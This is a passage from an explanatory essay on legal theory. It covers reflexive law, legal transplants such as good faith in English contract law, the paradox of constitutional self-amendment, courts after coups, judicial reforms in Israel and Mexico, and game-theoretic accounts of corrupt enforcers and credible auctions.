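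Luhmann doubted that reflexive law solved the problem. According to Ubilla, he had two main worries. One was overstrain, because a law that keeps adapting to other people's activities might stop providing stable expectations. The other was the "burdens of reflexion", because judges divide the world into legal and illegal, and Luhmann doubted that they could also treat this division as just one of many equally good ways of seeing things. He thought reflexive law could at most make lawyers more aware of how little their concepts match what other people are doing. Teubner himself conceded in 1993 that reflexive law could not remove the barriers between law and the activities it regulates, and thought it could only improve the regulator's chances.

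Ubilla looks for common ground in a distinction that Luhmann took from information theory. Redundancy is the part of a legal arrangement that stays the same, and variety is its capacity to take in something new. Increasing one usually seems to reduce the other. A fixed speed limit is predictable but doesn't adjust for fog, while a duty to drive "reasonably" adjusts to any conditions, but it is hard to predict what it will require. Luhmann accepted, however, that new legal forms occasionally increase both redundancy and variety. Ubilla calls the forms that do this reflexive legal forms.

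Ubilla's example is the conservation right, which Chile added to its property law in 2016. It lets a landowner grant someone else a lasting right to have the land's environment conserved. Courts already know how to handle registered property rights, and the parties can write a conservation plan that suits the particular forest or wetland.

Ubilla also argues that judges do not need to master systems theory to meet the demands of reflexion. Legislators can study how earlier regulation failed, with help from people trained in both law and sociology. Steering then means making coordination more likely without guaranteeing a result. This is close to Popper's piecemeal engineering, though a piecemeal engineer might still hope to choose the result.

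### Can a rule keep its meaning when it moves?

A European Community directive of 1993 tested these theories. It made a standard term in a consumer contract unfair if, contrary to "good faith", it created a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. Britain implemented the directive through regulations in 1994. German lawyers had used good faith for decades, but English judges had rejected it as a general duty. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, called a duty to negotiate in good faith "unworkable in practice".

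Comparative lawyers disagreed about what happens to such an import. In *Legal Irritants*, Teubner (1998) sets out the positions of Pierre Legrand and Alan Watson before giving his own. Legrand held that legal transplants are impossible because a rule's meaning comes from the legal culture around it, so only the words can be transferred. Watson, a legal historian, thought that borrowing was the main source of legal change. Rules had moved successfully between societies with very different economies, and he thought this was because lawyers need an authority to cite and would rather copy a rule than invent one.

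Legrand and Watson are partly addressing different questions. A historian can show that a rule spread to twenty countries without showing that judges in all twenty understand it alike, or that it works equally well in each. Teubner objects that Legrand treats a society's culture as a single whole and cannot explain the many transfers that went smoothly. He also thinks Watson overlooks the political and economic pressures that make lawyers look abroad for rules.

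In Teubner's own view, an imported rule acts as a legal irritant. Local lawyers have to reinterpret it using their own concepts, and doing so changes those concepts too. If the rule is also closely tied to politics or business, people in those fields will respond in their own ways and create new problems for the lawyers. Rules without such ties are easier to transfer. On this point he drew on the jurist Otto Kahn-Freund, who had criticised the import of American collective labour law into Britain because such rules depend on the distribution of political power.

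Good faith had close ties to German business. German courts had used it to add duties to contracts, limit the abuse of rights, and rewrite bargains after drastic changes of circumstance. Scholars had organised the results into an elaborate system. The duties suited an economy in which companies had long relationships with their banks, suppliers and employees, and trade associations helped set standards. British companies faced more short-term financial pressure and stronger competition, and their trade associations were weaker.

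Teubner predicted from this contrast that English judges would reason from the facts of familiar relationships, such as landlord and tenant, rather than build a German-style system. They would use good faith mainly to restrain powerful organisations, because British business had few arrangements to which duties of close cooperation could apply. He therefore expected an attempt to unify European law to produce new differences.

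One piece of Teubner's evidence is weaker than he suggests. In *George Mitchell v Finney Lock Seeds* (1983), a merchant sold farmers the wrong cabbage seed for about £200, and they lost a crop worth over £61,000. The contract limited the merchant's liability to the price of the seed. Teubner writes that the House of Lords counted the term's use throughout the seed trade against it. But Lord Bridge said this fact alone might have been equivocal. He found it decisive that seed merchants commonly settled justified claims for more than the term required.

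### What English courts did after 1998

The House of Lords first interpreted the imported phrase "good faith" in 2001, in a case about a bank that kept charging interest after a court had ordered a borrower to pay by instalments. Lord Bingham said that it meant "fair and open dealing". He added that the idea was not wholly unfamiliar to British lawyers, since the eighteenth-century judge Lord Mansfield had championed it. The court found the bank's term fair. As Teubner had expected, it worked from the facts of the transaction and did not adopt the German system.

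The idea of good faith also spread beyond consumer contracts. In *Yam Seng* (2013), a dispute over the distribution of Manchester United toiletries, Mr Justice Leggatt found an implied duty of honesty and said that what good faith requires depends heavily on context. He thought long-term "relational" contracts, such as franchises, might require more cooperation. He cited the European consumer rules among the signs that English hostility to good faith was out of step with other countries.

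In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser applied this reasoning to the contracts between the Post Office and the people who ran its branches. The Post Office had pursued many of them for shortfalls that its faulty computer system had produced. His decision fits the prediction that judges would use good faith against powerful organisations. It fits less well with Teubner's doubts about cooperation, because Fraser based the duty on the long-term, trusting character of the relationship.

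Other judges resisted. In 2013 the Court of Appeal repeated that English contract law has no general doctrine of good faith, and in 2016 Lord Justice Moore-Bick warned that such a doctrine could undermine the terms the parties had agreed. English and German law remained far apart. It is hard to say how much the directive contributed to the changes that did occur, because English judges also drew on American scholarship and on decisions from other common law countries.

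Teubner's larger claim, that irritants cannot be domesticated and set off fundamental change, has less support. Lord Bingham's appeal to Mansfield looks much like domestication, and the phrase does not seem to have changed how British companies do business. Outsiders also kept some influence over its meaning. In 2013 the European Court of Justice told national courts to ask whether a seller who dealt fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. The UK Supreme Court applied this test two years later, when it upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park.

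The directive's practical purpose arguably fared better than its central concept. The Office of Fair Trading, a consumer agency, persuaded many businesses to drop or rewrite unfair terms without going to court. Parliament kept the good faith test in the Consumer Rights Act 2015, and the test remained in force after Britain left the European Union. Outsiders who wanted fewer unfair terms got much of what they wanted, but the directive did not produce the uniform European contract law that others had hoped for.

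### Objections to the theory

The sociologist Erhard Blankenburg attacked reflexive law soon after Teubner proposed it. According to Teubner, Blankenburg wanted researchers to describe tendencies and countertendencies in what lawyers do, without announcing a new stage in the evolution of law. Blankenburg also pointed out that procedural law is centuries old, and he suspected that the supposed crisis of regulation was mainly a German preoccupation.

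Teubner replied that legal evolution, as he understood it, has no necessary direction. He described the theory of autopoiesis as a still unproven heuristic for generating hypotheses. He agreed that procedures are old but thought it still worth asking which ones suit activities that largely govern themselves. His reply clarified his position but did not supply the observations of legal practice that Blankenburg had asked for.

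Some critics say that the theory cannot be refuted. Luhmann defines a legal system as closed and then defines its autonomy by this closure, so the conclusion that it is autonomous is true by definition, as Baxter acknowledges. Whether English judges had copied German law exactly or ignored it, Luhmann could have said that they did so through English legal operations. Teubner's predictions are more useful because English courts could have proved them wrong.

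In Luhmann's theory, a binary code is supposed to be what makes each system a single system, but he gives politics two codes and is inconsistent about the economy's. Baxter adds that a court which awards $11,413 in damages has done more than choose between "legal" and "illegal". He would drop the binary code and say that legal communications share a theme, the question of legal validity. This keeps much of the theory while making it less mechanical.

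The theory also largely leaves out people and power. Lourenço reports the complaint that Luhmann writes about systems as if they were persons and pays too little attention to institutions and the people who communicate in them. Teubner answers that law can be autonomous in his sense and still depend heavily on politics. He leaves "the concrete acting individuals" out of his definition of the legal system because he wants to explain how legal acts connect with one another.

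That division of labour is reasonable for a sociologist, but it leaves out things a designer needs to know. In the 2001 bank case, the House of Lords found the term fair after the Court of Appeal had found it unfair, although both courts belonged to the same legal system and read the same regulations. To predict or influence the result, an outsider would have had to know who the judges were, how they had been appointed, and which court had the last word.

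### The dispute over the "legal singularity"

If judges and officials reinterpret what outsiders give them, a designer might try to leave them less to interpret. The legal scholars Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie defend such a programme in their 2023 book *The Legal Singularity*. As Markou recounts their case, they start from the harm of legal uncertainty, since many people cannot afford to find out what the law requires of them, while powerful parties can exploit the doubt. Aidid and Alarie expect computers to make the law steadily more definite, until practically every legal question has an immediate and just answer. They call this state functional completeness.

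They support the prospect with their own models of an American tax doctrine that disregards transactions with no real economic purpose. The models predicted court decisions with over 90 percent accuracy. They would keep judges and give them better information. They answer critics who value the openness of legal language by arguing that human judges already make predictable mistakes, which especially affect women and people of colour. They also say that computers would work from established rules and facts, as lawyers do.

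Markou accepts that existing legal systems are slow, expensive and unequal, but argues that law depends on how people connect and revise building blocks such as legal categories. When a lawyer persuades a court that an old category does not fit a new case, the decision can change the law for everyone. Markou cites the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who contrasts a new precedent, which can overrule an old one, with a new data point, which only adds to the data a model already has.

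In Markou's account, discretion moves to the people who choose the data, set the thresholds and decide what counts as an exception. Suppose software classifies a woman as ineligible for a benefit because her income varies from month to month. An official can check whether the software applied its category correctly, but she may have no way to challenge the category itself at a hearing. Markou calls the result engineered autopoiesis. It keeps the vocabulary of law but replaces argument and revision with a system of control, and he concludes that it would no longer be law.

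This conclusion depends on accepting Luhmann's definition of law, and Markou allows that someone could accept the whole analysis and still prefer the replacement. A claimant who waits two years for a hearing might well prefer it. Markou's practical proposals don't require the definition. He wants people to be able to challenge the categories as well as the individual result, and a different body with a different system to hear appeals, because running the same model again would produce the same result.

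Markou's warning also suggests a limit to the self-reference thesis. Software can apply its designers' choices before any official considers the case, as it did when New York assigned pupils to schools, so its suppliers might have more control over what an institution does than the drafters of a European directive do.

Courts can still restrict how outside tools are used. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that the judge who sentenced him had used a commercial program's estimate of his risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores but required written warnings about their limits and said that a score must not determine the sentence.

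## Who can change the rules for changing the law?

The Wisconsin Supreme Court could restrict sentencing software because state law gives it final authority over how trial judges pass sentence. Legislators who disliked the ruling could change that law, and if the court struck down their statute, they could ask voters to amend the state constitution. Each step relies on a higher rule about who may change the lower one. The highest written rule is usually the clause on amending the constitution, and it is not obvious that this clause can validly authorize its own amendment.

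### Ross's puzzle

The Danish jurist Alf Ross gave his fullest account of the problem in the journal *Mind* in 1969. Suppose a constitution makes an amendment valid if, and only if, three-quarters of the states ratify it. Reformers want to lower the requirement to two-thirds, and three-quarters of the states agree. In *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, the philosopher Peter Suber sets out Ross's reasoning as a deduction, which in this case runs as follows.

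1. An amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of the states ratify it.
2. Three-quarters of the states have ratified a new clause, under which an amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of the states ratify it.
3. So an amendment is valid if and only if two-thirds of the states ratify it.

Lines 1 and 3 conflict when 70 percent of the states ratify an amendment. In a valid deduction, the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true, but here the conclusion is false if the first premise is true. Ross inferred that no rule can authorise its own replacement by a rule that conflicts with it. Ordinary amendments, such as a new clause about income tax, do not raise this problem because they leave line 1 unchanged.

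Ross's own solution was an unwritten rule above the constitution. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that the amendment clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. Nobody can change this rule. The unwritten rule makes the two-thirds clause valid, so the old clause never has to authorise something that contradicts it. Suber objects that the only evidence for such a rule is that Ross's argument requires one. A logician may find a gap in the law, but only legislators or judges can fill it.

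### Hart's replies

Hart had already answered an earlier version of the puzzle in 1964. He wrote that the old procedure applies until the new one replaces it, and the new one applies from then on. The two do not conflict because they apply at different times, like a shop's winter and summer opening hours.

Ross replied that this confuses two kinds of contradiction. No one can be under conflicting obligations from two laws that are never in force together, but the laws' contents still conflict, which is why the later one displaces the earlier. He also denied that a repealed rule can still be the source of another rule's authority. If a legislature repeals the statute that created a court, the court usually disappears too. Suber thinks that a careful enough logic of time could probably remove the contradiction, but that Ross's point about repealed rules would remain.

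Lawyers do not seem to share Ross's concern. Scottish courts still apply the Leases Act of 1449, although the parliament that passed it ceased to exist in 1707. A follower of Ross could answer that the treaty uniting Scotland with England kept the old Scottish laws in force, but the two parliaments that enacted the treaty also ceased to exist under it.

Hart also replied that legislators who make a new rule are not deducing anything. Suber builds his solution on this remark and on Hart's view that law rests ultimately on acceptance. He compares a constitution to a contract that forbids any change to its terms. The parties can still change it, because its authority comes from their agreement rather than its wording. Likewise, a new amendment clause is valid if officials and the public accept it, even if it logically contradicts the clause used to adopt it.

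The history of the American states supports Suber's view. He counted 47 that had amended their own amendment clauses, and found no case of a court striking down such a change for any reason. New Mexico made its change under pressure from Congress, which in 1911 refused to admit the territory as a state until its voters had decided whether to make their new constitution easier to amend. They voted to do so, adopting a rule for changing the law that outsiders had written.

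Acceptance is easier to see afterwards than at the time. Hart suggested that when a court answers a fundamental constitutional question nobody foresaw, it may get its authority to do so only because people accept the decision. He wrote, "Here all that succeeds is success." This describes what happens well enough, but it gives no guidance to a judge who must decide before anyone knows whether the decision will be accepted.

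### Kelsen's basic norm and Wade's political fact

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen traced the validity of each law to a higher one. A parking fine is valid because of a by-law, the by-law because of a statute, and the statute because of the constitution. If lawmakers adopted this constitution under an earlier one, the chain continues until it reaches a first constitution that no earlier law authorised. Kelsen ended the chain with an assumption, the basic norm, that one ought to behave as the first constitution prescribes. He needed an assumption because he held that facts alone, including the fact that people obey, never show what anyone ought to do. Anyone who treats a parking fine as a legal duty, and not just as a demand for money, makes this assumption.

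Lawyers have reason to assume a basic norm only for a legal order that people by and large obey. If revolutionaries overthrow a monarchy and officials and citizens start following the republic's rules, the basic norm changes. The old law of theft may continue word for word, but it is now valid because the republic has adopted it.

In the 1960s Kelsen began to describe the basic norm as a fiction. Duxbury (2007) treats this as one of two radical changes Kelsen made to his theory late in life. The other was to accept that two conflicting norms can both be valid in one legal system, which Duxbury finds wholly unconvincing. If Kelsen was right about conflicting norms, Ross's puzzle is much weaker.

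In *The Basis of Legal Sovereignty* (1955), the English lawyer H.W.R. Wade asked why English courts obey Acts of Parliament. No Act can have created the rule that courts must obey Acts, since judges would have had no reason to obey that Act unless they already followed the rule. Wade concluded that no Act can abolish the rule either. He called it "the ultimate political fact" on which all legislation depends, and said that it was in the keeping of the courts. For example, English judges enforced the acts of a republican parliament in the 1650s, but treated the same acts as void after the monarchy returned in 1660.

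Wade's view resembles Hart's account of the rule of recognition as a practice among officials, but Wade gave judges a larger role. He also thought the rule could change only through a kind of revolution, which need not be violent. When the House of Lords set aside part of a 1988 Act because it conflicted with European Community law, he said a revolution had taken place. Others thought the judges had only applied the 1972 statute by which Parliament had accepted Community law.

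### Courts after a coup

On 7 October 1958, President Iskander Mirza of Pakistan abolished the constitution and put General Ayub Khan in charge of martial law. The Supreme Court was about to hear *State v Dosso*, the case of a man whom a council of elders had convicted of murder under a colonial regulation. A lower court had ruled that the regulation violated the constitution's guarantee of equality. On 27 October, hours before Ayub forced Mirza out of office, Chief Justice Muhammad Munir, citing Kelsen, held that a successful coup is a lawful way of changing a constitution. The guarantee of equality was therefore no longer in force, and the regulation stood.

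Munir had judged the new order effective after twenty days, and its founder lost power within hours of the ruling. Munir had also turned a theory about how jurists understand law into a rule for deciding cases. The Supreme Court itself made this criticism in *Asma Jilani v Government of the Punjab* (1972), in which a daughter challenged her father's detention. The court overruled *Dosso* and called General Yahya Khan, who had taken over from Ayub in 1969, a usurper. But Yahya had already resigned after Pakistan lost a war with India, and the judges left many of his acts in force because they thought undoing them would cause chaos.

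Pakistan's 1973 constitution made it high treason to overthrow the constitution by force. When General Zia-ul-Haq seized power four years later, the Supreme Court upheld his rule as a matter of necessity.

In Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, two sets of judges reached opposite conclusions about the same government. Ian Smith's white minority government declared independence from Britain in November 1965 and issued its own constitution, which Britain treated as void. Stella Madzimbamuto challenged the detention of her husband, Daniel, in *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke*. In January 1968, the Rhodesian appeal judges, who owed their posts to the previous constitution, held that Smith's government had effective control and could lawfully do whatever its predecessor could have. Most of them did not yet recognize it as the lawful government.

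In July the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for Rhodesia, ruled by four to one that the detention was unlawful. Lord Reid accepted that a usurper's government can become lawful once it has clearly won, but not while the lawful ruler is still trying to regain control. The Rhodesian judges then held that the Privy Council no longer bound them and that Smith's government was lawful. Daniel Madzimbamuto stayed in detention, and two judges resigned that year.

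Kelsen's theory is hard to apply to such cases because judges have to assess how effective a new regime is, and their own decision to recognise it or not makes it more or less effective. Wade's theory fits Rhodesia better, since each court was recognising a different political fact. But Wade left out the jailers, who took their orders from Smith, so the Privy Council's declaration that the detention was unlawful made no difference in the prison.

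### Israel's court and its Basic Laws

A legislature can try to redesign a court without a coup. Because it acts under the same legal system as the judges, they cannot dismiss its acts as easily as they could dismiss a general's decree.

Israel has no single written constitution. Its parliament, the Knesset, passes Basic Laws, many by an ordinary majority, and since 1995 the Supreme Court has used these laws to strike down other statutes. In July 2023, Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition amended a Basic Law to stop courts from annulling government decisions they found extremely unreasonable. The court annulled the amendment on 1 January 2024. According to Monash Lens' *Israel's Supreme Court ruling* (2024), the judges held by 12 to 3 that they could review Basic Laws and by 8 to 7 that this amendment was invalid. The majority reasoned that the Knesset may not use a Basic Law to destroy Israel's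 character as a Jewish and democratic state.

No court in Israel had annulled a Basic Law before, and no text clearly gave this one the power to do so. The court claimed that power when it struck down an amendment that legislators had passed to weaken it. Ministers denounced the decision, but the amendment remained void.

They tried again in March 2025 with an amendment changing how judges are chosen. *Knesset moves to dismantle Netanyahu government's judicial reforms* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the amendment replaced two representatives of the bar on the nine-member selection committee with lawyers chosen by politicians. It also removed the power of the committee's three judges to block Supreme Court appointments. Supporters said that judges should have no veto over who joins them, while opponents feared for the courts' independence. At a hearing in June 2026, nine of the eleven serving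 justices strongly criticised the change, according to The Times of Israel's *Coalition scored successes in judicial overhaul*.

The court may not need to decide the case, because the Knesset may repeal the amendment first. Netanyahu's opponents won control of the Knesset in October 2026, and the amendment took effect when the new members began their term. On 30 November the new Knesset voted 60 to 43 in favour of repeal. AFP's *Israel parliament passes key step to overturn Netanyahu's judicial reform* (2026) reports that the repeal still needed two more votes and that nobody had yet formed a new government.

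Some officials had meanwhile come close to rejecting the court's authority altogether. In June 2026 the cabinet resolved not to respect a court decision about the country's broadcasting regulator. The regulator would have had to choose between the cabinet and the court if it had ruled on the sale of a television channel. It had not done so, as Sharon reports in *High Court annuls controversial government appointments to broadcast regulator*, so the cabinet's threat went untested.

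### Mexico's elected judges

Mexico's ruling party, Morena, amended the constitution in September 2024 to replace the country's judges and have voters elect every judge. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had proposed the change after the Supreme Court ruled against several of his policies.

A justice then drafted a ruling that would have kept elections for the Supreme Court but annulled them for other judges. On 5 November 2024, seven of the eleven justices supported it, one fewer than the court required. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico to move forward with judicial elections after Supreme Court stalemate* reports that Chief Justice Norma Piña tried to lower the requirement to six votes and failed. But Dillon (2024) points out in *SCJN Closes Judicial Reform Debate in Morena's Favor* that the constitution required only six. The reform had introduced this lower number for a future court of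 nine. Had the court applied it, the seven justices could have used the reform's own voting rule to annul part of the reform.

Alberto Pérez Dayán, one of the four who voted against the draft, disliked the reform but thought the court had no authority to review changes to the constitution. He thus applied the institution's own criteria and let the legislature's plan go ahead. An eighth vote might not have been enough, because leaders of the ruling party had said they would ignore a ruling against the reform, according to The New York Times' *Mexico's Top Court Dismisses Proposal to Invalidate Judicial Overhaul* (2024).

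Mexico's legislature decided that judges should be elected. On 1 June 2025, voters elected about 2,600 of them, with turnout of only 13 percent (Diario Libre, *Sheinbaum propone aplazar elección de jueces de México para 2028*, 2026). Some of the winners were close to Morena.

The new system has needed corrections. In May 2026 Congress passed an amendment, now in force, that moved the second round of elections from 2027 to 2028 and set up a commission to improve the choice of candidates. *Aprueban reforma judicial de Sheinbaum en México* (Blanco, 2026) quotes a law professor who called the amendment "the reform of the reform of the reform".

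On 24 November 2026 the elected justices presented further proposals to the Senate. *Entrega Corte al Senado propuesta para frenar evaluaciones punitivas en el PJF* (Crónica, 2026) describes a problem they left out. Under Article 94 of the constitution, the court's presidency changes every two years and goes to whoever won the most votes. Under Article 97, which the reformers forgot to update, the term is four years. Mexico therefore has two conflicting rules in force at once, which Kelsen came to think was possible. The court's president, Hugo Aguilar, has asked Congress to resolve the conflict.

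The judges are also under pressure from the government. Buendía Hegewisch's opinion column *Reforma judicial* describes a judge whom the new disciplinary tribunal barred from office after President Claudia Sheinbaum publicly accused him of freeing criminals. The columnist says the tribunal punished the judge for his approach to reducing sentences, without accusing him of taking bribes from criminals.

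### What force can settle

Outside force can replace a legal order, as it did in Pakistan, but the new order becomes law only when officials treat it as law. Until then, a general's decree is no more law than the demand of Hart's gunman. This supports the mildest version of the self-reference thesis, that outsiders succeed only through insiders. The claim that outsiders cannot reliably foresee the results also has some support. Israel's legislators wanted a weaker court but got a stronger one, and officials themselves caused that unexpected result.

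It does not follow that outside design is impossible, because officials can accept exactly what an outsider has written, as New Mexico's voters did. Ross's puzzle does not show that it is impossible either, since American states amend their amendment clauses despite the puzzle.

An outsider with enough power can also choose the officials whose acceptance matters. Wade suggested in 1980 that Britain should change the oath judges take if it wanted a bill of rights that later parliaments could not repeal. The next year, General Zia required Pakistan's judges to swear to uphold his new constitutional order. Those who refused, or whom he did not invite to swear, lost their posts. Mexico's legislators used elections to similar effect. Occupying armies that drafted constitutions have had comparable power over the officials who would put those constitutions into practice.

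Even so, an oath only gets a judge to accept who makes the law. The designer also needs the judge to apply hundreds of rules in cases the designer will never hear about, and the judge may have a career to protect or friends to help.

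## What can a new rule change if its enforcers have aims of their own?

In the second-price auction described earlier, everyone bid honestly, and Ann, who valued the painting at 10, won it and paid Ben's bid of 7. But only the auctioneer sees the sealed bids. An auctioneer who invents a bid of 9 can charge Ann 9, and she can't tell that the bid is fake. The argument for honest bidding depends on the auctioneer being honest too, but the auctioneer can make more money by cheating.

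An auctioneer who ran second-price auctions in Connecticut admitted that he had charged a trusting elderly customer the full amount of his mailed bids, even when the next-highest bid was much lower. Akbarpour and Li (2020) quote this confession in *Credible Auctions* and ask which auctions a selfish auctioneer would run honestly.

### Auctions that are not worth rigging

Akbarpour and Li assume that the auctioneer speaks to each bidder privately, as if by telephone. Bidders see only whether they won and what they themselves paid. A deviation from the rules is safe if everything each bidder sees has an "innocent explanation", meaning it could also have happened in an honest auction. An auction is credible if the auctioneer prefers following the rules to any safe deviation. The second-price auction is not credible, because the auctioneer can profit by inventing a bid.

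In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid. Ann knows what she bid, so the auctioneer cannot charge her more without her noticing. This auction is credible, but Ann now has to guess what Ben will bid.

In an ascending auction, Ann does not have to make that guess. The price rises until one bidder remains, and each bidder stays in until it reaches the most they would pay. Ben drops out at 7, and Ann pays about 7. The auctioneer could pretend that somebody else was still bidding and push the price towards 9, but does not yet know that Ann would pay 10. If her limit were 8, she would drop out and the painting might go unsold. Akbarpour and Li prove that this risk is enough to keep the auctioneer honest, provided the seller has set the most profitable minimum price in advance.

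The overall result is a trilemma about three properties a seller may want in an auction: everyone bids just once, honest bidding is best whatever the others do, and the auction is credible. Among the auctions that earn the seller the most on average and charge only the winner, some have two of these properties, but none has all three. The proof assumes that bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution.

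The result depends on what the auctioneer and the bidders know. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the most profitable first-price auction stops being credible if the seller has private information about her own costs, because she can then gain by secretly quoting the last bidder a slightly lower minimum price. The ascending auction still works. If all the bidders announced their bids publicly at the same moment, the auctioneer could not invent one. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) studies auctions in which bidders can send messages to everyone taking part, not only to the auctioneer.

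Designers can therefore make some enforcers more honest by changing what they learn and when, or by letting the people they deal with share information with each other. A court that publishes its judgments lets litigants check whether it treated them like everyone else. But noticing that an official has cheated helps only people who can act on it. Ann can refuse to pay more than she bid, but a prisoner who notices that the judge ignored the statute needs another official to release them.

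### Hurwicz on the guardians

Leonid Hurwicz, the founder of mechanism design, addressed this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). People play what he called the true game, which includes both the moves that the rules allow and illegal ones such as inventing a bid, bribing an inspector or refusing to pay. The rules work as intended only if somebody makes the illegal moves less attractive than the legal ones. Hurwicz therefore rejected the claim, sometimes made by economists, that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself because nobody in it gains by changing only their own choice. That claim takes only legal moves into account.

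The enforcer may be corrupt too. The lecture's title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could keep his wife faithful by having her guarded, because nobody could trust the guards. A second set of guards could watch the first but would need watching too, and so on without end.

Hurwicz thought the series of guardians could stop. Some enforcement needs no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. He also believed that a few officials, whom he called intervenors, are honest by conviction and have enough power or standing to discipline others. Voters can also act as the top level of guardians, because they can remove a supervisor who tolerates corrupt subordinates, and the same officials guard the voters against crime.

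Ambitious officials may enforce a rule even if none of them is honest. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Higher judicial officials arranged a sting operation and had the corrupt members arrested. These officials were not elected, but the arrests helped their careers and protected them from blame.

He also imagined three guards in a circle, each watching the next. This ends the regress only because he assumes that a guard who is watched behaves honestly. The three could instead agree to split the treasure. Hurwicz admitted that his examples were "casual empiricism", and he cited Prohibition in the United States as a case where enforcement never worked. His examples show that enforcement can work, but a designer can't tell from them which arrangement will hold. Myerson adds, in the lecture on Hurwicz's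 ideas, that only the promise of large future rewards can deter high officials from abusing their power. The leader who makes that promise must then have a reason to keep it.

### Basu's officer

In *The Republic of Beliefs*, the economist Kaushik Basu (2018) models the enforcer as a player in the same game as everyone else. In the usual economic analysis of law, a person thinking of opening a coal mine compares the revenue *R* with the cost *C*. If a new law forbids mining and imposes a fine *F* with probability *p*, the mine is worth opening only if *R* − *C* − *pF* is positive. Basu objects that a law is only ink on paper. The owner pays the fine only if an inspector decides to impose it, and the calculation leaves out the inspector's reasons for doing so.

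Basu starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two citizens, here called Dana and Emil. Each can cooperate, for instance by keeping waste out of a shared river, or defect. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the other gets 1. Without a fine, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 2.

A law now requires an officer to fine every defector 2. If the officer enforced it automatically, this would solve the problem, because defecting against a cooperator would yield 6 instead of 8. But Basu gives the officer payoffs too. Each cell in the table lists the payoffs of Dana, Emil and the officer, in that order.

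| | Officer ignores defection | Officer fines defectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| **Only Emil defects** | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| **Only Dana defects** | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
| **Both defect** | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

An officer might get a payoff of 1 for doing the job and 2 for taking bribes from defectors instead. If nobody defects, the officer has nobody to take bribes from.

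Suppose both citizens cooperate and the officer fines defectors. Dana would drop from 7 to 6 by defecting, and so would Emil. The officer would drop from 1 to 0 by ignoring defection. Nobody gains by changing course alone, so this is an equilibrium.

Now suppose both citizens defect and the officer ignores it. If either Dana or Emil alone started cooperating, that citizen's payoff would drop from 2 to 1. The officer's payoff would also drop from 2 to 1 if the officer started issuing fines. So this too is an equilibrium, although the law is the same. In every other cell of the table, at least one of the three would do better by changing their choice.

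The game has the same choices and payoffs before and after the legislature acts, so both equilibria existed before the law. The law can only lead people to expect the first equilibrium instead of the second. The payoffs in the table determine how strong that expectation must be. Let *q* be Dana's estimate of the probability that the officer will fine defectors. If Emil cooperates, Dana gets 7 by cooperating and 8 − 2*q* on average by defecting. If Emil defects, she gets 1 by cooperating and 2 − 2*q* on average by defecting. Either way, she should cooperate only if *q* is more than one half. The officer should issue fines only if the probability that both citizens will cooperate is more than one half.

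A law can therefore raise everyone's estimates from 10 to 40 percent without changing anyone's behaviour, while a rise from 40 to 60 percent changes everyone's. The officer also gets more in the bad equilibrium than in the good one, and so has a motive to let people think the law will have no effect. But if the officer fails to spread that doubt and faces two citizens who cooperate, the officer can do no better than enforce the law.

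Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, tested Basu's idea with 288 students in Kosovo, where many people regard the courts as corrupt. Some students played officials who could demand a bribe for a service they owed to a citizen. In one version, the experimenters automatically fined both sides if the bribe came to light. In another, they fined only the official and returned the bribe to the citizen, which gave citizens a reason to report. Officials demanded significantly fewer bribes in this version. The experimenters then added a judge whom the official could pay for a favour. The judge kept the payment whether or not he granted the favour, but granting it raised the original bribe's chance of staying hidden to 80 percent. Bribe demands rose again, to a level not significantly different from the one under the rule that fined both sides.

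This fits Basu's account, since the judge earned the same by upholding the law, and the students apparently expected the judge to look away. However, the experimenters did not measure those expectations directly. Adding the judge also gave officials a new way to escape punishment, so the two games differed in more than the students' beliefs. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) gives some further support from an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor was present, because people expected the monitor to expose it.

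### When an announcement is enough

In *Laws and Authority* (2016), Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite independently reached a conclusion like Basu's. They imagine a "Game of Life" that includes everyone and every physically possible action. A statute against theft does not change what anyone can take or whom anyone can lock up. Game theorists call such a statement cheap talk because it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. If everyone pays a 12.27 percent tax because judges and jailers would punish those who did not, they could all have behaved the same way without a tax law.

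People sometimes ignore a law that is in force, or follow one that is not. The United States Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without due process, but during the Second World War officials imprisoned Japanese Americans born in the country and took their property. The courts, including the Supreme Court, allowed this. After the United States took California from Mexico, people there continued to apply Mexican law for a long time.

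The argument has acknowledged exceptions. Passing a law may give people new information, or make them feel guilty about something they used to do happily. Hart's officials, who treat a valid law as a reason to act, would also be an exception, because passing a law itself changes what they want to do. In a country with many such officials, a new law's success depends less on whether citizens happen to have the right expectations.

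Mailath and colleagues define people as having authority over something if, given how others respond, they can make it happen by what they say. They don't need to hold an office. If John proposes an Italian restaurant and his friends all go there because each expects the others to, John has authority over where they eat. He would have none if his friends usually followed someone else's suggestions instead.

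An outsider can have this kind of authority. In a game from Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, strangers wearing name tags sit in a circle, and each secretly writes down one player's name. If they all write the same name, everyone gets 100 dollars and the person named gets 200. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, somebody walks in, puts a crown on one player's head and leaves. The players may well all name the person with the crown, so the visitor can settle the result without playing the game or paying anyone.

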